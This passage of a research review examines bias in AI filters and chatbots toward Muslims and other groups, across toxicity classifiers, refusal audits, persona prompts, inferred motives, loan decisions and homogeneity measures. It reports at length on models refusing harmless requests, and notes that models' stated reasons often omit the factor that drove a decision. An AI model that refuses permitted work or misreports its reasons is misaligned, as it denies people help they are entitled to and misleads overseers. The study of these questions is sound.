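In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google showed that a real classifier had learned this kind of shortcut. They had trained it on discussions among Wikipedia editors to recognise toxic comments, and it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained certain words naming a group. One of these was "gay", which appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The researchers tested the classifier by putting different group names into the same sentence. The classifier was a neural network, so moving beyond simple word counts did not remove the problem.

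Later researchers reached the same conclusion. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) summarises their findings that toxicity classifiers often associate identity terms with harm because the training data are skewed, and so wrongly flag too much text about the groups those terms name.

In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou found a strong association between Muslims and violence in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. They gave it the opening of a joke, "Two Muslims walked into a", and let it continue. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports that about 66% of the continuations were violent. GPT-3 also completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. The bias was far stronger for Muslims than for any other religious group in the study.

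GPT-3's answers resemble those of the American students who most often mentioned terrorism. The answers reflect an association common in the surrounding culture, but we can't infer from them how the student or the model would judge a particular Muslim. GPT-3 was writing a story, not making a decision about anyone. Developers now build many filters on language models, as Islam and colleagues did, so a filter could inherit the association from its underlying model. The filter's later training could also weaken or remove the association, so the filter itself has to be tested.

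### The same sentence about seven groups

The most careful recent test of filters gives only weak support to the first prediction. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used HateCheck, a collection of short English test sentences that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. HateCheck includes 421 templates that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful whichever group they name and 96 are harmless.

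In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the sentences to four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model had to label every sentence "hateful" or "non-hateful", state its confidence and give a short reason. All four did well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones.

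To find out whether the group made a difference, Wang and Song calculated an "excess error" for each one:

Δ(g) = average over all templates of [ e(t, g) − mean of e(t, h) for the other six groups h ]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model wrongly flags the Muslim version of 12 of the 96 harmless templates, and an average of 3 for each of the other groups. The excess error for Muslims is then (12 − 3) / 96, or about 9 percentage points. Every group appears in the same sentences, so a difficult sentence can't produce a gap by itself. Wang and Song calculated excess error separately for harmless sentences that a model flagged and hateful ones it missed.

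Before Wang and Song controlled the wording, some models seemed to over-flag certain groups. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. On identical templates, GLM's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. At most five misflagged sentences account for the remaining excess. Most other gaps in over-flagging shrank towards zero, and Wang and Song do not single out a remaining gap for Muslims.

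The gaps that did survive were in the hate that the models missed:

| Model | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess missed hate against women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 |

The figure for MiniMax is too small to distinguish from chance, but the other three are large enough. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points. The confidence interval for missed hate included zero for every other combination of model and group, including all four models' results for Muslims.

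The models' stated reasons suggest what went wrong. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful and described it as dislike of one individual. When the same sentence was about trans people, Hy4 described it as hostility to a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its label, so this is better evidence of how the models justify the difference than of what causes it.

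Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. GLM's gap hardly changed. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and adding it led Hy4 to miss 13 hateful sentences about them that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Hy4's gap for immigrants rose to 6.7 points.

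The worked example in reverse may explain the gap. People write about women constantly and mostly without hostility, so in the text that models learn from, "women" may be a weaker sign of hate than "Muslims" or "trans people". Nobody has tested this explanation on the four models. If it is right, the same kind of learning can lead a filter to flag too much about one group and too little about another. The stereotype of a dangerous out-group would predict only the first error.

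The drop in over-flagging counts against the first prediction to some extent. It probably reflects more than a change in testing methods, because Dixon and colleagues had also used matched pairs. Today's language models seem to be better than the 2018 classifier at telling a mention of a group from an attack on it. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on its sentences and could do worse on new ones.

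The test is also rather coarse. With 96 harmless templates, one extra mistake changes a group's error rate by about a percentage point, so a gap of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. Labels also don't show changes in the score that don't cross the threshold. A filter whose score for a harmless sentence rose from 0.05 to 0.42 when the word "Muslim" appeared would have passed this test at a threshold of 0.5, but it would flag such sentences if its operator lowered the threshold to 0.4.

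A bigger limitation is that Wang and Song studied hate-speech labelling, not misuse detection. In hate-speech labelling, "Muslim" usually names the possible victim, and the model has to decide whether someone is attacking them. A misuse classifier has to decide whether someone is planning harm, and "Muslim" may describe the person under suspicion. A model could treat all seven groups equally as victims and still be more likely to flag one of them as suspect.

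MiniMax wrongly labelled as hateful 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate to challenge it. It made this mistake about equally often for each group, but the mistake can still burden some groups more, because people who often receive abuse have more of it to quote.

### Suspicion or clumsy protection

Chatbots can also react to a group's name by refusing to answer. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download, using more than 7.1 million pairs of prompts and answers. Some of the prompts came from ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements about 13 groups. About half the statements are hateful and half are harmless. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos.

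These refusals read more like protection than suspicion, though they initially seem to confirm the first prediction for a different religious minority. In one example, the prompt was a statement by someone who was proud to be Jewish and loved their people. A closely related model, Llama-3-8B, replied that it could not write anything people might see as discriminatory on grounds of religion or ethnicity. Al Hasan and Biswas call this over-protection. They suggest that the makers of safety training data focused on hate against prominent racial and religious groups, though they say they can't verify this from the models' behavior.

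If they are right, the cause is the one in the worked example. A model whose training data contains "Jewish" mainly in prompts it was supposed to refuse may learn to refuse prompts that contain the word. Llama-2, an older model in the family, made a similar mistake when someone asked how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It declined to help harm any living being. The word "kill" is enough to explain that refusal, so there is no reason to conclude that Llama-2 was hostile to software or protective of it.

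The counts in the worked example don't show whether the 120 harmful comments were threats by Muslims or abuse directed at them. The word's ratio would be 13.5 in either case. A filter trained on abuse of Muslims may therefore block a Muslim's innocent question, just as one trained on terrorist propaganda would. The difference still matters to someone studying the filter, because only the association learned from propaganda resembles the belief that Muslims are dangerous.

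The audit gives little sign that over-protection protects people, which makes it harder to defend. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of giving harmful answers to toxic ones (r = −0.032). Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.19% of toxic prompts about Jewish people and 0.04% of those about Muslims. These rates are very low and depend considerably on which model judges the answers, but they don't suggest that Jewish people gained much from the extra refusals.

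The harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people are different sentences from those about other groups, so the 16.32% figure does not come from a matched-pair test. More of the prompts about Jewish people may deal with subjects such as persecution, which might lead the model to refuse whoever the victims were. Wang and Song's gaps shrank when they kept the wording the same, and this one might too. Refusal rates also vary greatly between models. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family, refused only 1.99% of the harmless prompts, while Airavata, a small model from India, refused half of them.

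Changing a group's role in a request could show whether a chatbot's refusals protect the group or treat it as a threat. If the refusals are meant to prevent insults, they should be most common when the group could be the target, as in a request for a joke about Muslims. If the chatbot treats Muslims as a threat, it should also refuse more often when they are the ones acting, as in a question about how Muslim charities send money abroad. Asking the same question about Christian charities would show how many of those refusals are due to the subject of money.

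The 2026 paper *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested nine models by asking them to "detoxify" hate speech, which means rewriting it without the hatred. This request is meant to make text less harmful, so refusing it protects nobody. The models still refused some of these requests, and texts about nationality (bias ratio 1.63) and religion (1.49) were over-represented among the refusals. The meaning of a text affected refusals more than swear words did.

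These results fit clumsy protection of the groups better than suspicion of them, since their members were the targets of the abuse. But political ideologies also had a high ratio, 1.36, which an effort to protect vulnerable minorities would not easily explain. The models may have learned to avoid sensitive subjects in general. The refused texts also often mentioned several groups, and the researchers could not always tell which words had led to the refusal.

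### "Alone with a Muslim"

In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, produced a public example that looked much more like suspicion. According to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, the answer to the query in its title reportedly told users to leave the area or call 911 if they felt unsafe or faced an emergency. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), information retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra describes getting a similar answer for "am alone with a muslim" but not when he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu". The query contains no threat, yet the answer treats the Muslim as a possible source of danger, which an effort to protect Muslims from insult can't explain.

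Mitra also warned that other people had reported similar answers about other religions and identities. Google's results probably vary with the user, the place and the time, and the system may choose among possible answers at random. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) got emergency advice about being alone with "an African" and "an Indian". By contrast, Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the advice for someone alone with "a Brit" was to offer tea and remark on the weather. It also quotes Google as admitting that the results "aren't what they should be".

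A stereotype of Muslims alone therefore can't explain the warnings. They may reflect a broader association between danger and people from outside the West, although Mitra's harmless result for "hindu" doesn't quite fit that explanation. An AI Overview is also an answer to a search, not a filter's assessment of a user. To find out whether queries about Muslims produce more warnings than queries about Indians or Africans, someone would have to run each query many times under the same conditions and compare the counts.

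## Whether the same request looks more hostile from some people

Duncan's white participants saw more violence in an ambiguous shove when the person shoving was Black. The second prediction is that filters make a similar mistake, scoring a harmless question higher or refusing it more often when the person asking is Muslim. Reacting to the word "Muslim" in a text is a different mistake, so the matched pairs used to test this prediction must differ only in who sends the request.

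### Motive and refusal

In such a test, researchers could measure the motive a model infers and whether it refuses. Hostile attribution is an error about the person's motive, but most researchers have measured refusals, which are much easier to count.

A chatbot's suspicion of a user and its refusal of a request can occur separately. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety rules, uses the question "What documents are needed to verify someone's identity?" A notary might ask this before a signing, or a thief before impersonating somebody. One chatbot could infer that the user is probably a thief and still list the documents, because the list is public. Another could refuse without inferring anything about the user, because the question resembles the fraud examples in its training data. The first chatbot has made the same error as Duncan's participants,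 but a test that counts refusals would flag only the second.

A misuse classifier's score is ambiguous in the same way. A high score may mean that this user seems likely to do harm, or that the content would be dangerous whoever had it. Outside researchers mostly test chatbots and the language models behind them, because anyone can see a refusal but companies seldom share their classifiers' scores.

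### Answering for a Muslim

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with prompts that named one of 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman". The models had three harmless jobs: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging how polite a text is, and judging how offensive it is. Any refusal was therefore a false refusal. These are some of the averages across models and tasks:

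| Persona | False refusals |
|---|---|
| Black person | 14.67% |
| White person | 12.34% |
| Transgender woman | 8.43% |
| Muslim | 8.33% |
| Christian | 5.62% |
| Atheist | 4.49% |
| Man | 4.32% |

Models refused about one and a half times as often for the Muslim persona as for the Christian one, which fits the second prediction. But they refused even more often for the white persona, which a stereotype of dangerous minorities can't explain. The researchers also fitted a regression to separate the effect of the persona from those of the model, the task and the wording. The estimated odds of refusal were about 2.4 times as high for the Muslim persona as for the Christian one, and about 2.4 times as high for the white persona as for the Muslim one.

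A more basic problem is that nobody in these conversations claimed to be Muslim. The researchers asked the model how "a Muslim person" would label a text, so it had to speak for Muslims. In one kind of refusal they describe, the model replies that it is an AI without opinions or beliefs. A model trained to avoid generalising about race and religion might well refuse to say what a Black, white or Muslim person finds offensive. There would be some reason for that, since neither the world's 2 billion Muslims nor its Christians agree among themselves about what is offensive.

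The researchers' method of counting refusals may also have inflated some of these figures. They counted any answer that began with a phrase on their list, which included "I'm sorry", "I cannot", and the word "no" followed by a comma or full stop. An answer that began "No, a Muslim person would call this polite" would therefore have counted as a refusal. They did not have people check the results.

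The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task and then the persona. In the offensiveness task, Llama-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, refused 87.36% of the prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, from the following year, refused 0.10%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B refused none. A few older models therefore account for much of the gap between Muslims and Christians, and some of the newer ones refuse too rarely to show much of a gap.

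Google's later Gemma model, by contrast, refused more often than the earlier one. Gemma-7B refused 0.19% of the offensiveness prompts, and Gemma-2-9B refused 13.18%. Without a persona, Gemma-2-9B refused only about 0.03%, so nearly all of its refusals depended on the persona. The problem therefore doesn't necessarily disappear as models improve, although all 16 models are now at least two years old.

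### Telling the model who you are

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, came closer to testing the second prediction by giving the identity to the user. They asked two models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, a short bio said that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Other versions had no bio, and the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The unfinished sentences were the same in every version. The models produced over 24,000 responses.

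One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so the refusal results come only from the other, Google's Gemma-3-12B. Stating that the user was Black raised Gemma's probability of refusing by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was white. The Singaporean bio lowered it by 1.8 points.

Of the 1,743 responses that failed to do the task, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Only 38 were outright refusals, and the white bio led to more of those (15) than any other version. Haq and Saldías count both because the user goes without an answer either way, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure harm. But asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence seems to reflect confusion about the prompt, so it is weak evidence that the model treats the user as suspicious.

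The counts of evasions also help to separate the effect of a Black identity from the effect of having a bio at all:

| How the prompt presented the user | Evasions, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Bio: Black | 630 |
| Bio: white or Singaporean (average of the two) | 424 |
| No bio, African American Vernacular English | 116 |
| No bio, standard English | 95 |
| No bio, Singlish | 16 |

Adding a white or Singaporean bio raised evasions from about 4% to 19%, and changing the stated identity to Black raised them to about 29%. (The second figure comes from subtracting the others from the total.) Adding a bio therefore had a larger effect than changing the identity in it, though changing that one word still added hundreds of evasions.

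Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect lowered refusals, which is clearly true in comparison with the bios. But African American Vernacular English produced slightly more evasions than standard English without a bio, so only Singlish did better than an ordinary prompt. They suggest that needless refusals occur because safety training has made the model react to explicit identity words rather than to the way people write. The table fits this hypothesis fairly well. When users stated an identity, the model often withheld an answer it would otherwise have given.

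Many chatbots now remember facts about their users and use those facts in later conversations. Haq and Saldías warn that someone who had mentioned their race once could keep getting worse service without knowing why. The same could happen with religion, but the bios in their study didn't mention it.

A model that refuses less can still judge a speaker harshly. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when the only sign of race was features of African American English in their writing. Those features set off few refusals in Gemma, and measuring refusals alone would have missed the negative judgements in these other models.

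### Refusing for reasons other than suspicion

Details unrelated to religion or race can also make a model more cautious. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that four small models refused more harmless requests when the user first claimed a professional authority that the models couldn't check. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. A lawyer who explains why they need an answer may therefore be refused more often than someone who gives no explanation. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), most models refused more harmful tasks when given a short biography of the user, including one that disclosed a mental health condition. The models were right to refuse those tasks, but their refusals also depended on information about the user.

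Other biographical details can worsen a model's answers even when they don't suggest danger. Haq and Saldías describe work by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, who added short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B more often withheld information from users described as having less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States, and more often patronised them. Refusing to answer a science question makes little sense as a response to a threat, so condescension seems the better explanation.

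A model may also infer a user's politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with users' declared age, gender and ethnicity, and with the American football team they supported. Teams with more conservative fans tended to get more conservative patterns of refusals (a correlation of 0.42). The model seems to have inferred political views from the team and adjusted which political requests it would accept. Newer models also shift their political answers to suit the user, though *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated ideology changed those answers much more than race or gender did.

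If a chatbot refused Muslim users more often than users who said nothing about themselves, it might be reacting to biographies in general, talking down to people it associates with other countries, or assuming that Muslims hold certain political views. Comparing Muslim users with Christians whose biographies are otherwise identical would rule out the first explanation but not the other two. To rule those out, a researcher would need to know what the model inferred about the user.

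### When the request really is harmful

In some studies, the refusals concerning Muslims are the right response. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write hostile material about 41 groups, such as an essay arguing that members of a group should not hold important jobs in technology. They used the same 800 templates for every group, changing only the group, which gave 32,800 requests. The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

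Every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Christians and atheists were the next least protected of the ten religious groups. Among nationalities, the models readily wrote abuse about Americans, Canadians and the French, but were much more likely to refuse when the targets were Mexicans.

These refusals protect Muslims, and the fault is that the models were willing to write abuse about other people. The result fits Al Hasan and Biswas's suggestion that safety training has concentrated on hatred against a few prominent groups. It also shows that a single "refusal rate for Muslims" could mislead. If the rate combined hostile requests about Muslims with ordinary questions from Muslims, it would rise as models refused more of the hostile requests, and a reader could mistake the rise for suspicion of Muslims.

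*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) describes requests for help with acts that are illegal under Chinese and American law, and varies the user's religion, occupation and other characteristics. In both countries, models gave safer answers to religious users than to non-religious ones. Taken alone, that might look like distrust of religious people or an assumption that they would prefer a law-abiding answer.

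The study also found that groups the model rated low in warmth or competence were significantly more likely to get help with crime, which is hard to explain by distrust. Warmth included friendliness, sincerity and moral intent, so if refusals came from suspicion of bad intentions, the groups rated least warm should have received the least help. The model may have been following another stereotype, that such people are the ones who commit crimes, which would make helping them with a crime seem a natural continuation. No experiment in the study separates that explanation from others.

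Requests like these also leave little room for assuming hostile intent, because a person who asks for help with an obvious crime has already revealed it.

### How much malice models see

The most detailed evidence on inferred motives comes from a story about a whistleblower. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared language models with participants in earlier research by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one version of the story, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. He either keeps quiet or reports it to his company, the regulator or a newspaper. Brotzeller and colleagues had asked 201 people to write why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, complete a sentence about his reasons 100 times for each of the four endings.

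| Who answered, and what they had read | Answers that named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues |
|---|---|
| People, original story | 8.5–16.3% |
| Gemma, original story | 0–1% |
| Gemma, with a sentence about moving an armchair | 0–7% |
| Gemma, with a sentence giving Stephan a grudge | 55–93% |

The ranges cover the four endings. Gemma readily recognised malice when the story gave a reason for it, but almost never supplied a reason itself. The armchair sentence shows that not just any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

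Nine other models, including four recent Claude models, gave similarly charitable ratings to a doctor who had reported a colleague for fraudulent billing. On a six-point scale, the Claude models rated his wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than human participants did, and they rated his concern for other people higher.

Wu and Shi tested whether Gemma suspects malice but has learned not to mention it, and found no sign of a strong hidden suspicion. They trained a probe, a simple detector that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something, on short texts that stated why a person had acted. They scaled its readings so that texts stating a wish to harm scored 1 and texts stating a sense of duty scored 0. When the doctor reported the fraud within his clinic, the probe gave 0.10 and Gemma's own rating was −0.02. When he went to the authorities,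 the figures were 0.16 and 0.01. Neither difference between probe and rating was statistically significant. If Gemma had been hiding a strong suspicion, the probe's readings should have been well above its ratings.

The probe did work when the story said outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague: its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. But it detects only one pattern of internal activity, so it might miss suspicion that Gemma represents in another way. Wu and Shi could not examine the Claude models' internal activity.

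These results count against the idea that language models are generally quick to infer hostility. They are little evidence about prejudice, because the story never varied the whistleblower's religion or race. Suppose a model attributed malice to a Christian whistleblower in 1% of its answers and to a Muslim one in 3%. Both rates would be lower than people's, but the model would still be three times as likely to attribute malice to the Muslim. The studies of hostile attribution in children have the same gap.

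The grudge sentence suggests how prejudice might enter even when a model infers malice only if given a reason. The model may count facts that should be irrelevant as reasons. If being Muslim worked like a weak version of the grudge, a Muslim-sounding name alone would raise the share of malicious explanations. Replacing "Stephan" with "Mohammed" would test this directly, though most people admire reporting fraud, so it leaves less room for suspicion than a question about encryption.

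### Loans and other judgements about people

A few researchers have tested whether changing a person's religion changes a model's decision about them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes paired versions of an application and compares the decisions. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, acted as a loan officer. Some applications stated the applicant's religion, and others only suggested it through the applicant's name.

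| Comparison | Signal | Difference in approval for the Muslim applicant, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim and Jewish | Stated | +5.7 |
| Muslim and Buddhist | Stated | +4.2 |
| Muslim and Christian | Name | +3.5 |
| Muslim and Hindu | Name | +3.0 |
| Muslim and Buddhist | Name | −3.2 |

Most of these differences favour Muslims, contrary to the second prediction. They are small, and the comparison with Buddhists changes direction depending on whether the application states the religion or implies it. Results from tests of stated identity may therefore not hold for names. Arcuschin and colleagues adapted the comparison from a 2023 study by Babak Hemmatian and colleagues, who found that Muslim-sounding names produced stronger associations with violence in GPT models than the word "Muslim" did. But loan decisions depend mostly on whether somebody will repay, so a model could associate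 Muslims with violence and still approve their loans.

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, also favoured applicants from minority religions, by 3.7 points across 2,500 applications. In one example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed its decision. Its reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debt as too great a problem, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same debt as outweighed by other strengths. This looks rather like Duncan's shove with the favouritism reversed, because the model interpreted the same evidence differently depending on whose it was. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion as a reason. A researcher who asked a model why it had refused a Muslim user might therefore get an answer that never mentioned religion, even if religion had caused the refusal.

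For the MIRAGE benchmark, from June 2026, Mohammad and Sheikh wrote case files in which the evidence could fairly support either outcome. Studying hostile attribution requires this ambiguity, because religion may have no chance to affect a decision when the evidence clearly favours one outcome. The tasks include moderating posts, assessing loans, summarising refugee claims and screening job applicants. Each file has versions for a Muslim, a Christian, a Jew, a Hindu and a secular person that differ in a single phrase. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the results in their draft as placeholders, so for now the benchmark offers only a design.

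The design's main measure has a weakness because it averages the size of the difference within each pair and ignores the direction. If a model decided every case by tossing a coin, its two decisions would differ in about half of all pairs, and the measure would show a large asymmetry even though the model had no preference for any religion. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report a version that keeps the direction, which is more useful for detecting bias. If a model declined 35 of 1,000 cases only in the Muslim version and 15 only in the Christian version, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

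### The missing experiment

None of this work shows whether a model infers more malice from an ambiguous request when a Muslim sends it. An experiment to test this would be fairly easy to build because most of its parts already exist.

The experiment would start with requests that could plausibly have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* gives both kinds of purpose for each of its questions, as in the case of the notary and the identity thief. Everyday computer security questions would supply more. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) points out that the same chatbot may have to polish a scammer's fraudulent email and draft a reply that wastes the scammer's time. It recommends measuring failures to refuse harmful requests together with refusals of harmless ones, since a model can improve on either by getting worse on the other. The experiment should therefore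 also include some plainly harmful and some plainly harmless requests.

Each request would then go to the model several times, with user biographies that differed in one word, such as "Muslim", "Christian", "Hindu" or "atheist". Some users would have a biography that didn't mention religion, and others would have no biography, to measure how much caution a biography causes by itself. Names would need to be tested in a separate set of prompts with no stated religion, because the loan results for Buddhists reversed.

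The researchers would record whether the model helped. They would then ask it, in a fresh copy of the same conversation, what the user was probably trying to do, because asking before the model answered could change the answer. Psychologists do something similar with the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which describes unclear social situations and asks people why the other person behaved that way. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) is about using language models to score the answers, and a similar scorer could handle thousands of a chatbot's explanations. With an open model, the researchers could also apply a probe like Wu and Shi's, in case the model's explanation of the user's motive leaves something out.

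Researchers should include a stated purpose in some requests to see whether better information removes a gap in treatment. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) examines how five models handle requests for academic articles, datasets and CVs from people in different countries. As a next step, it proposes a similar test of whether models would follow legitimate criteria, such as the intended use or ethics approval, if a request included them. It also recommends giving the model an explicit option to decline, because without one a researcher may learn which people a model prefers but not which it would turn away.

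With motive and refusal both on record, a gap between Muslim and Christian users could take three forms:

| | More refusals for Muslims | Equal refusals |
|---|---|---|
| More malice inferred for Muslims | The closest match to hostile attribution | Suspicion that doesn't affect whether the user gets help |
| Equal malice inferred | A reaction to the word, or some other cause | No gap |

A result in the top left cell would most strongly support the second prediction, but it would not show whether the model holds an attitude towards Muslims. The top right cell also matters, because a model that rated requests from Muslims as more hostile but still helped might do more harm in another role, such as deciding which of a company's accounts a human investigator should examine.

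The bottom left cell would mean that the comparison with human prejudice had failed at this step, even though Muslim users were still being refused answers. The problem would also need a different fix, because correcting the model's estimates of people's intentions wouldn't help if those estimates were already the same for everyone.

Outsiders could run all of these tests on public chatbots now. To test a misuse classifier, they would need the company's cooperation, because the classifier may score a whole account, including its name, location, payment details and past messages, and only the company can change one of those while keeping the rest the same.

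## How differences within a group are lost

The third prediction is that filters miss differences within a group, such as the one between a Muslim sermon against violence and a speech in favour of it. This could happen because the model represents the group as more uniform than others, because its training data contains too little of the group's variety, or because people wrote a rule that treats very different posts the same way. Only the first cause would resemble out-group homogeneity in people.

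### How alike a model's characters are

For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They used 13 formats, such as biographies, horror stories and social media profiles. They collected 500 texts for each combination of format and group, or 52,000 in all.

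To measure how alike the texts were, they ran each one through BERT, an older language model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meaning or grammar get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Five hundred texts make 124,750 pairs, and a high average over those pairs means the model keeps writing much the same thing. In the most similar pair about African American men, both heroes live "in a world divided by prejudice" and overcome stereotypes through compassion.

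Pairs of texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar than pairs about White Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.037 between women and men. Even the largest gap is modest. If the similarities followed a bell curve, a random pair about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

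ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority, which explains part of the gap. But the gap remained when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other topics. They suspected that the training data contained less text about minorities, or that more of it was stereotyped, but they couldn't inspect it. If they are right about the amount of text, the cause resembles the small-sample explanation of out-group homogeneity.

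They also said their result matched a human tendency to see low-status groups as more uniform. Chappe and Brauer's review weakens that comparison, because it found almost no support for the idea that a group's status affects how uniform people think it is.

A more serious doubt is that BERT could represent texts about Black Americans as similar even if ChatGPT had written varied ones. Lee and colleagues found the same racial gaps with six other ways of computing embeddings, but these could share the flaw. Two of the same researchers, Lee and Lai, therefore avoided embeddings in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 give one-word or very short answers about 18 features of everyday situations and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen answers would differ. This chance is 0 if the model always gives the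 same answer and 0.5 if it alternates between two. Across five studies, the bias varied greatly with the situation and the wording of the prompt, and they concluded that the earlier finding might partly reflect the embedding models.

The settings used to generate text matter as well. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature 0 it nearly always takes the most probable word. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, showed GPT-4o mini computer-generated faces and had it write 50-word stories about them, 3,000 at each setting. The table gives the extra similarity in standard deviations:

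| Temperature | Black compared with white | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

The racial gap shrank as the temperature rose and reversed at the top of the range, while the gender gap grew until the temperature reached 1.5. Lee also varied a second setting, top p, which excludes the least likely words, and found a racial gap between 0.09 and 0.42. The bias was in the expected direction in 19 of 20 tests across race and gender.

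The exact sizes of the gaps are less reliable than that count. The default temperature and the default top p describe the same configuration, so Lee in effect ran it twice, and the racial gap was 0.25 in one run and 0.16 in the other. If the reported standard errors of about 0.002 were right, a difference that large would be nearly impossible. Each story appears in many pairs, so a million comparisons provide far less evidence than a million independent ones would.

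*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) tested whether the bias comes from how predictable a model's word choices are, using stories that six models wrote about four groups defined by race and gender. Differences in predictability did not account for the bias, so a higher temperature is unlikely to fix it reliably. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found a similar pattern in images. All three generators tested made faces classified as Black more alike than those of other racial groups. This test also relied on embeddings, in this case of faces.

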